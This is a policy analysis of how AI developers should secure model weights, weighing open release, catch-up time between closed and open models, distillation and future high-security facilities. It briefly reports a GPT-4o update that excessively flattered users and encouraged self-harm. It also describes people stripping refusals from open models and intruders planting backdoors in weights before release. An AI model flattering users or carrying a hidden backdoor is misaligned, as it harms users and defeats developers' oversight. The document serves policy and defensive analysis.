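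The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a further promise to have "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027. The word "internal" suggests each company may write its own. None of these commitments sets a minimum level of weight security, though the regular meetings would be a natural place to negotiate one.

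Auditors can't do much if the standards are weak. Gallagher argues that rules written by the companies will converge on the weakest standard, and recommends copying financial auditing. In the United States, an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gallagher also notes that the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, a hundredth of the yearly cost of the higher security level in the worked example. A company that broke its own security policy could save far more than it paid in fines.

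Gallagher quotes the policy writer Dean Ball's objection that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Lawmakers could address this by using RAND's distinction between goals and benchmarks. A law could state which attackers a company must be able to stop, while a technical body kept the list of measures up to date.

Anthropic has proposed a federal law with security requirements for model weights, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Developers would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing the most lenient one. The government could block risky models.

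An American law might not bind a Chinese developer with an equally capable closed model. If the law covered two of the three developers in the example and attacks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 48.8 to 27.8 per cent. If thieves moved to the third developer instead, the chance wouldn't fall at all.

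## How does a decision to release weights openly change the calculation?

Weak security creates a risk that weights will be stolen, while open release makes them available to everyone. A developer that releases a model therefore has to justify the decision in light of what any attacker could do with the weights, including attackers who could never have stolen them. The release also raises the public baseline, which weakens the case for other developers to guard similar models.

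The marginal-risk test comes from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues and a report that year by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and it was made for release decisions, not for theft. It assesses a release by what it adds to the tools people already have. Critics of open models had often shown that a model could give dangerous answers but had not checked whether a search engine gave them too. The NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restricting open weights. Open-weight models are far more capable now, but most of the argument about releasing them still uses the 2024 test.

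### Every attacker at once

Google recommends only level 2+ for models that help with biological weapons, partly because the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. An open release removes that protection. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse open weights into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published tricks;
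- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain and re-engineer the whole model;
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise are comparable to the developer's own.

An open release gives all four groups access to the weights, and the stronger groups can help the weaker ones. A professional team can remove a model's refusals and publish the modified version, which an ordinary user then only has to download. Tse and colleagues conclude that a model may need to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability if its developer plans to release the weights.

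The earlier worked example, which separated criminal groups from a hostile state, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the developer guards its model at the higher security level and no comparable model is public. Suppose also that the criminals and the state could each do $2 billion of harm with the model, and that amateurs, who could never steal it, could together do $1 billion.

| Group | Chance of theft in a year | Harm with the model | Expected harm if guarded | Expected harm if released |
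|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 0% | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| Criminal groups | 2% | $2 billion | $40 million | $2 billion |
| Hostile state | 3% | $2 billion | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Total | | | $100 million | $5 billion |

Dropping to the lower security level would raise the expected harm from $100 million to $400 million. Releasing the weights would raise it to $5 billion, an increase about 16 times as large. Releasing also saves the $100 million cost of the higher level, so its benefits would have to be worth at least $4.8 billion to justify it. The gap in expected harm narrows over time because a guarded model could still be stolen in any later year, but it stays large for a long while.

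The table leaves out two points in favour of release. Defenders get the model at the same time as attackers, whereas a theft gives it only to the thief. The developer can also add mitigations before release, for example by filtering the training data or weakening one dangerous skill, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that stolen weights pose similar risks to published ones, but potentially without any of the mitigations. So a planned release may do less harm than a leak of the same company's best closed model.

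### What a release does to other developers

Suppose a rival has a closed model equal to the one in the table. Before the release, protecting the rival's model at the higher security level was worth $300 million a year to society. After the release, that protection prevents almost no misuse. If the rival's own framework has an exception like Google's for comparable models, or a clause like OpenAI's on careless competitors, the rival can now use it. The EU's exemption may also apply if the rival's model is slightly worse than the published one.

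The rival isn't wrong to make this calculation, which oddly means that publishing a more dangerous model gives other companies reason to lower security on more of their closed models. Lower security saves those companies money, which is a benefit of the release, but it also makes them easier targets for tampering. A developer deciding on a release should count both effects, though neither is easy to estimate.

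Williams and colleagues describe how one company's decision to release a model with weak protections could lower standards at others. Meta considers a model's benefits when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold, which may make it more willing to release one with weak protections. Other companies compare their own models with Meta's, so they may then weaken their protections too, even though they never weighed those benefits themselves.

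### What the benefits are worth

In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter in favour of open-weight models. It argues that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they can be breached or can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and weakens competition. The letter says open models let a large community look for flaws and build defences, as happened with open-source software.

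The comparison with open-source software is only partly right, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code to see what it does. Outsiders can still test an open-weight model much more thoroughly than a closed one, and some research on how models work internally is impossible without the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

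A developer can provide part of this benefit without a full release by giving vetted researchers access on its own machines. Sending them copies is riskier. If 50 organisations hold the weights and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40 per cent.

The effect on defence is harder to judge. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and search its systems for flaws without sending sensitive data to another company. But Zhang doubts that broad access will continue to favour defenders, because an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to cover every weakness. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. AISI points out that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the best closed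 systems time to prepare. Publishing a frontier model's weights ends that head start, so defenders probably benefit most if they get the model some months before everyone else.

The economic benefits are the hardest to get without full openness. Companies can build products on an open-weight model without depending on its developer, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it themselves. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that if American rules penalise open-weight models, other countries will lead in them.

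Nobody has a good figure for these benefits. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of the economic impact of advanced open-weight models and relied on parallels, such as a study that projected open-source software would add about 2.2 per cent to national GDPs in the long run. That estimate covers a vast body of software, so it is little help in estimating the value of one more model.

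If a developer measures the harm of a release against what is already public, it should measure the benefits the same way. When a good open-weight model exists, researchers can already study it and companies can already build on it, so releasing a second one adds less benefit as well as less harm. Both the extra benefit and the extra harm are largest when nothing comparable is public.

### What the developer gives up

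A developer that releases a model's weights openly can no longer see how people use the model, stop them, or take it back. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the Hugging Face website. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but couldn't have made anyone use it.

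A website can still remove a model, which makes it much harder for casual users to find, but determined users will keep their copies or get them elsewhere. Licences also offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

People routinely remove safeguards from open models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed, and thousands of such versions of advanced open-weight models overall. Many people who use these versions presumably just dislike being refused, so the counts don't measure harm. The evidence of harm is clearer for image models. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

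Users can also damage safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service may therefore make it less safe without noticing.

Nobody can undo an open release, so waiting has a value that it wouldn't have for a closed service. Suppose a release would bring $1 billion of benefits in its first year, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has an undiscovered ability that would do $30 billion of harm. Releasing it now would lose $500 million on average. If six months of further tests would certainly reveal the ability, the developer could wait, give up half the benefits, release the model only if it was safe, and gain $475 million on average. With a closed service, the developer could launch at once and withdraw the model if the tests went badly,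 although some harm might occur in the meantime.

The example makes optimistic assumptions about testing. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If the six months of tests had only a 50 per cent chance of finding the ability, waiting and then releasing the model would still lose about $260 million on average, and the developer would do better not to release it.

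### Google's open-release exception

Google's framework lets the company depart from a recommended security level if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google would need a clause like this to publish the weights of any model above one of its thresholds, because published weights have no protection and would fail every recommended level.

The open-release exception is much broader than the one for comparable public models, which applies only when theft would add little harm. A model could add $5 billion of harm and still qualify for open release if Google estimated the benefits at $6 billion. The exception covers all the thresholds, including the one for models that can automate AI research. Google recommends SL4 for those models because theft could be catastrophic, yet its framework would let it publish their weights if it thought the benefits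 were large enough.

Google gives no criteria for this judgement. It doesn't say which benefits count, whether they include its own profits, or how certain it has to be. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework as a whole for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability, and this exception is a clear example. The wording also leaves open whether Google has to publish the model. Read literally, it would let Google lower the model's security after deciding that a release *would* do more good than harm, and then keep the model closed. That would make little sense, since the public would bear the risk of theft without getting the benefits, and Google probably doesn't intend it.

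However, the exception removes only the security requirement. Google must still approve the model's safeguards and a safety case before making the model available outside the company, which surely includes publishing its weights. Google acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards. A safety case for an open release would therefore have to show that the risk was acceptable with no working safeguards, even though Google had already judged the model capable of severe harm without them.

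That sounds almost impossible, but Google has two ways to make the case. For misuse, it can point to another company's public model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards, which means applying the marginal-risk test again. It also describes its decisions as "balancing safety with innovation", so benefits could influence what it considers an acceptable risk. The second would be more worrying, because it could justify a release that made the world considerably more dangerous.

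Tse and colleagues handle benefits differently, sorting models into three zones. A model in the green zone poses a broadly acceptable risk even after malicious fine-tuning, and its developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. Benefits help to decide how a developer shares a model in the yellow zone, but they can't move a model out of the red zone.

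The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closer to this view than to Google's. It says that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. A firm upper limit seems wiser than an open-ended comparison, because the benefits of a release are hard to measure and the developer has reasons to overrate them. But a strict limit would keep a red-zone model closed even if releasing it would save more lives through medical research than it endangered.

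The zones' reliability depends on tests that most developers don't do. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. Government reviews may not fill the gap, because the US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

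### How small steps add up

Small increases in harm add up, even when each is half the 10 per cent used in the earlier example of a drifting baseline. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each finds that its model adds only 5 per cent to the harm that existing public models allow, which it considers acceptable. After the tenth release, the harm is 63 per cent higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

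| Release | Increase over the previous baseline | Increase over the original baseline | Total harm, starting from $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% | $2.10 billion |
| 2nd | 5% | 10% | $2.21 billion |
| 5th | 5% | 28% | $2.55 billion |
| 10th | 5% | 63% | $3.26 billion |

Each developer in this example measured the harm added by its own release honestly and correctly, and no release added more than about $155 million. But the ten releases together added $1.26 billion of harm, and if they had been proposed as a single decision, it might well have been refused.

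Williams and colleagues call this gradual erosion a "boiling frog" effect, and note that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has warned of "risk creep". OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss was one such step, because it rested partly on a comparison with existing models, which Özcan and colleagues call a "moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests. Each of these models then became part of the baseline for the next.

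The total doesn't have to rise. If better defences reduced the harm by 5 per cent between one release and the next, the total would be slightly lower after ten releases than at the start. Tse and colleagues allow for this by judging a release partly by how much harm society can absorb at the time, so the same model might be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable in three years. But a developer using only the latest public baseline would calculate the same 5 per cent increase whether or not defences were keeping up.

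### Fixing the baseline or capping the total

One solution is to fix the baseline date. If developers had to compare every model with what was public in December 2026, and could add at most 25 per cent, the first four releases in the example would pass, but the fifth would take the increase to 28 per cent and fail. A cap on total harm works in much the same way, but it can also take account of better defences, allowing further releases if defences improve enough.

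The obvious objection to both rules is that they penalise careful developers for what others have released. The fifth developer's model adds the same 5 per cent as the first developer's did, but only the fifth has to stay closed. If a less careful company then releases a similar model, the careful one has given up the benefits of release and the public has gained very little. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

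A cap could even make matters worse, because developers who expected it to fill up would have a reason to release their models before they had finished testing them.

The objection is sound for guarding a closed model, since security can't undo what is already public, but it is much weaker for releases. A developer that keeps its model closed prevents the next 5 per cent, at least until someone else publishes an equal model. It makes sense to use today's baseline to decide how strongly to guard a model, and a fixed baseline or cap to decide whether to publish it.

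Most of the remaining unfairness would disappear if, once the cap is full, developers could still publish models that only match what is already public. Such a release adds almost no harm, so there is little reason to forbid it. Biosecurity offers a rough precedent. Williams and colleagues note that people may accept another laboratory working with a virus that several laboratories already study, but are more likely to resist work on a new pathogen. They add that these laboratories, unlike AI companies, work under strict oversight.

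The rule would need precise tests. If tests could only detect differences of more than 5 per cent, each developer could add 5 per cent and honestly report a match, and the total would creep up as before. Developers would have to show that the largest plausible difference was small. Somebody would also have to keep track of the total, which no single company can do. Companies also can't reduce the risk from weights their rivals have published. Governments would have to do that, mainly by working on defences, since they can't recall the models either.

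### Protecting weights before release

A developer that plans to release weights openly still has reason to guard them beforehand, because until the release it can still delay or cancel it. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests. In 2026, Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then gave wider access through its online service, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. If someone had stolen and posted either model during the tests, the results could no longer have affected whether the weights became public.

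The value of secrecy therefore depends on how likely the developer is to cancel the release. In the worked example, the higher security level prevents $300 million of harm a year for $100 million. If a theft matters only when the developer would have kept the model closed, the higher level prevents more expected harm than it costs once the chance of cancellation exceeds one in three. For a model that could do ten times as much harm, the threshold is about one in 30. A developer that already considers its model harmless can reasonably spend less on secrecy, but one that is still testing for dangerous abilities doesn't yet know whether it will release the model.

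A thief might also get a more dangerous model than the one the developer intends to publish. An early version may lack refusals or still have a skill that the developer plans to weaken. Test versions can be the most dangerous. OpenAI's maliciously fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss, for example, needed strong protection no matter how harmless the public version was. After the release, a developer has to keep guarding such copies or delete them.

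Tampering is an even better reason to secure weights before release. If an intruder changes a closed model, the developer can replace it as soon as somebody notices. But if an intruder plants a backdoor in weights just before they are published, every download contains it, and models that other people build from those weights may contain it too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who build on open weights inherit their flaws, and that the original developer can't make them install a fix. At 3 million downloads a month, a backdoor that went unnoticed for two months would be in about 6 million copies.

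Signed fingerprints help users check that a download matches what the developer published, but not whether an intruder altered the weights before the developer signed them. A developer planning a release should therefore control who can change the weights at least as strictly as it would for a closed model, and keep a trusted earlier copy for comparison. It can relax its limits on outgoing data as the release approaches, but its controls on changes are most important on the last day before release.

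## How long does a lower security level stay justified?

Each open release raises the public baseline, and each new closed model moves further ahead of it, so a comparison between the two can go out of date within weeks. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so once public models match a particular closed model, they will keep matching it, but the developer's next model may have no public equal. A closed model keeps its lead until an open-weight model matches it, a period called catch-up time.

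### How long catch-up takes

The best-documented estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones concern cyberattacks. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those that usually require ten years' experience. It then compared the release dates of open-weight and closed models with about the same success rate. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. On a 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. UK AISI therefore estimated in July that the lag was 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

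UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. In July it couldn't say whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models had made in April 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June. This suggests that one open-weight model has made that jump, and UK AISI concludes that the lag has stayed broadly the same.

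Other groups have measured general ability. Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models overall and on cyber tasks.

| Ability | Estimate by | Date of estimate | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | UK AISI | 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
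| Cyber | UK AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | CAISI | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| Cyber | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General | AISI, from outside data | December 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General | CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| General | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |

It isn't clear whether open-weight models catch up more slowly in cyberattacks than in general. Epoch AI's two figures, one of which is Barry's, suggest that they do, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports a lag of roughly half a year on long attacks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's test at the end of 2025, closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 reached the same point that summer.

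There is much less evidence about biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models about four months ahead of open ones, but that figure isn't specific to biology. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the model roughly matched o3 on practical laboratory knowledge less than four months after o3 came out. That is one test from more than a year ago, so a developer shouldn't assume the cyber figures apply to biology.

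The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 and more than eight months after GPT-5 scored 150.0. The lag is therefore five months if coming close to the earlier model counts as catching up, but more than eight if the public model has to match it. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* calls the definition behind Epoch AI's four-month figure generous. A developer that wants to lower its security should use the stricter definition, because it needs a public model that has matched its own.

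The lag also grows between open-weight releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, but a thief can download Kimi K3.1 Pro just as easily.

A shorter lag can leave the gap in ability just as large if models are improving faster. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a model that is 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lead would mean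 tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long. Newer models have already exceeded the February projection.

### From months to harm

The formula for the benefit of security treated the harm that a theft adds as a single amount. If a stolen model adds the same harm each month until a public model catches up, that amount is easy to work out:

marginal harm of a theft = monthly harm × months left until a public model catches up

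Suppose a stolen model would add $200 million of harm a month (an invented figure) until a public model matches it. A theft seven months before that point would add $1.4 billion of harm, and a theft one month before would add $200 million.

In the earlier worked example, the higher security level cost $100 million a year, which was worth spending if a theft would add more than about $667 million of harm. Dividing $667 million by the monthly harm gives the remaining lead, in months, at which the developer could drop to the lower level.

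| Monthly harm from a stolen model | The higher level pays while the remaining lead is longer than |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 13.3 months |
| $100 million | 6.7 months |
| $200 million | 3.3 months |
| $1 billion | 20 days |

At $100 million a month, a ten-month lead would justify the higher level for the first 3.3 months and a seven-month lead for about ten days, while a four-month lead would not justify it at all. The change UK AISI measured between 2025 and mid-2026 is therefore large enough to reverse the decision for a moderately dangerous model, but it hardly affects the decision for a very dangerous one.

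An attacker's wait for a comparable model can differ from the gap between release dates. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models attackers who have several routes to a substitute, such as theft, distillation or a rival's release. If the routes are independent and each one's chance of success stays constant over time, their rates add up. Suppose a state would need, on average, six months to get an equal open-weight model through a public release, a year to distil one, or two years to steal one from a rival. That makes 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 expected successes a year, or an average wait of about 3.4 months. A criminal gang that can only rely on the open release would wait six months on average, and longer if it lacks the hardware to run the model. Stealing the closed model would therefore save the gang more time than the state.

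The substitute must also be good enough for what the attacker wants to do with it. Commey points out that a model might replace another at finding software flaws but not at carrying out a whole intrusion. A developer should count the months left separately for each dangerous ability and use the longest.

### When harm doesn't build up steadily

Multiplying by the number of months gives the wrong answer if a thief can do most of the damage at once. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already published, but users hadn't received them. An attacker with such a tool can only exploit the flaw until users get the update, so the harm is concentrated in a short period.

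Suppose a stolen model could do $1 billion of damage in its first week by attacking flaws that defenders would otherwise have fixed before a public model caught up. A theft three weeks before the public model caught up would then do as much damage as a theft seven months before. A calculation that assumes steady harm of $200 million a month would put the harm from the later theft at about $140 million and wrongly favour the lower level.

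Some damage also lasts after a public model has caught up. Stolen secrets stay stolen, an intruder may keep hidden access to a network for years, and a rival that used the model for research keeps what it learned. Commey's model keeps one-time losses of this kind separate from harm that builds up over time. The same change works here:

marginal harm of a theft = one-time harm + monthly harm × months left

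In the example, a one-time harm above $667 million would justify the higher level until the day a public model caught up.

The steady calculation can err in the other direction when an attack takes a long time to prepare. If making a weapon takes 18 months and a comparable model becomes public five months after the theft, the thief starts only five months before others could. The theft may bring an attack forward without making one more likely. But if defenders would have used those five months to prepare, even a short head start could be disastrous.

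### Models that only their developer has

Estimates of catch-up time usually start when the closed model is released, but a thief can take it as soon as it exists. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company finishes a model three months before release and an open-weight model matches it five months after release, the real lead is eight months. At $200 million of harm a month, a theft on the day the model is finished would add $1.6 billion of harm, while counting from the release date would give $1 billion.

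Closed models can improve a lot without being released to the public. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the first, and it solved a simulated network that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A comparison limited to generally available models would have missed this improvement.

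The gap may have been wider by late 2026. On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new attack on certain problems in lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the attack. That same week, separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, The Record reported in December. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", however.

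If a closed model can find such weaknesses and no open-weight model can, a thief has nothing comparable to download. Neither Google's exception for comparable models nor the EU's exemption for inferior ones should then apply. Kimi K3.1 Pro's match with Mythos 5 doesn't change this, because UK AISI notes that Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model. Some of the harm would also be permanent, since someone who broke an encryption method could read messages they had recorded years before.

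### Distillation shortens the lead

A rival can also catch up without stealing any weights, by training its own model on a closed model's answers. This technique, called distillation, saves much of the work of discovering how to get good answers. Distillation is a common practice. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and that academics often distil commercial models for research.

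The dispute is about companies that secretly distill their competitors' models. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic has separately accused three of the six of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look unusual for a busy customer.

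Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek make many of the open-weight models used to estimate catch-up time. If the accusations of distillation are right, those estimates already include its effect. A developer that blocked distillation might keep its lead for longer, which would make guarding its weights more valuable. At $200 million a month, lengthening the lead from five months to eight would raise the harm from a first-day theft from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

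A rival can't start distillation until it can query the model. Distillation therefore shortens the company's lead after release, but not the period before release while the model exists only inside the company.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. It may speed up progress both overall and in cyberattacks, but the evidence doesn't show that it leaves a lasting weakness in cyberattacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at building exploits, which is plausible because safeguards on closed models block many of the answers that a rival would need to copy. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to American models on cyber tasks than overall, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks a few months after Kimi K3's poor results.

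### High security takes longer to build than a lead lasts

Companies can't wait for a comparison with public models before they start building stronger security. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, one to three years from now. It concentrates on the parts that take longest, such as secure buildings and chips with built-in protections. Chip makers need years to develop these protections, so a company has to ask for them while the chips are still being designed. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models could catch up with several generations of closed models before the first SL5 site opened.

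Even a company that had made all these preparations might be too slow, because switching SL5 on could still take the six months the draft allows. If it started on the day it released a model, it would reach SL5 at about the time an open-weight model caught up. It has to start before release, and preferably before it finishes training, when it can only forecast the model's capabilities.

Nevo warned that the United States would still be years away from being able to stop hostile states from stealing models if national security depended on it. Nevo also proposed that the government build small, highly secure pilot sites that can run finished models but can't train large new ones. These could serve as "emergency" facilities for a model that turns out to be critical only after training. Moving a finished model into an existing site should take much less time than building one. However, the copies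 used in training would already have been exposed, and the company would need somewhere else to train its next model.

Since the comparison comes too late, a company has to use forecasts to decide how much to prepare. Suppose preparing for a higher level costs $300 million, and in 2029 the company might have a model whose theft would do $20 billion of harm. If the higher level cuts the yearly chance of theft by 15 percentage points, as in the worked example, it would prevent $3 billion of expected harm a year, or $2.9 billion after its running costs. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of having such a model is above about 10 per cent. The company would waste at most $300 million if it prepared and open-weight models kept pace, but if it didn't prepare and they fell behind, no amount of spending could make up for the lost years of preparation.

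### Relaxing protection for older models

A company can still save money by protecting its models according to their age. The SL5 draft allows this because its strictest protections apply only to "covered models", which pass capability thresholds that the company designates. A company could stop treating a model as covered once an open-weight model had matched its capabilities.

Suppose a company releases a new frontier model every three months and each model keeps its lead for five months. The newest model always has between two and five months of lead left, or 3.5 on average. At $200 million a month, guarding it at the higher level prevents about $8.75 million of harm a month and costs about $8.3 million, so the higher level is barely worth keeping on permanently for the newest model. In the last few weeks before each release, it would cost more than the harm it prevents, but the company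 could hardly switch it off and on every three months.

The company could move its older models to a lower level, but the savings might be modest because much of the cost of high security is in buildings and staff that the newest model needs anyway. The bigger advantage may be that the company could run older models in more data centres and let more of its researchers work on them.

Mythos 5 is an obvious candidate for a lower security level, now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched it on simulated networks. Anthropic would still need to check the abilities that those networks don't test, especially building exploits. A developer should also wait until the comparable model's weights are public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available as a service from October, but nobody could download its weights until November.

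Relaxing protection for an older model shouldn't expose newer ones. If an older and a newer model share a network, a thief who gets through the older model's weaker defences may be able to reach the newer one. If the newer model was built from the older weights, stealing them would also give a rival part of the work behind it. Controls against tampering have to stay strict for as long as customers use the older model. Once nobody uses it, the company can delete the weights and stop paying to protect them.
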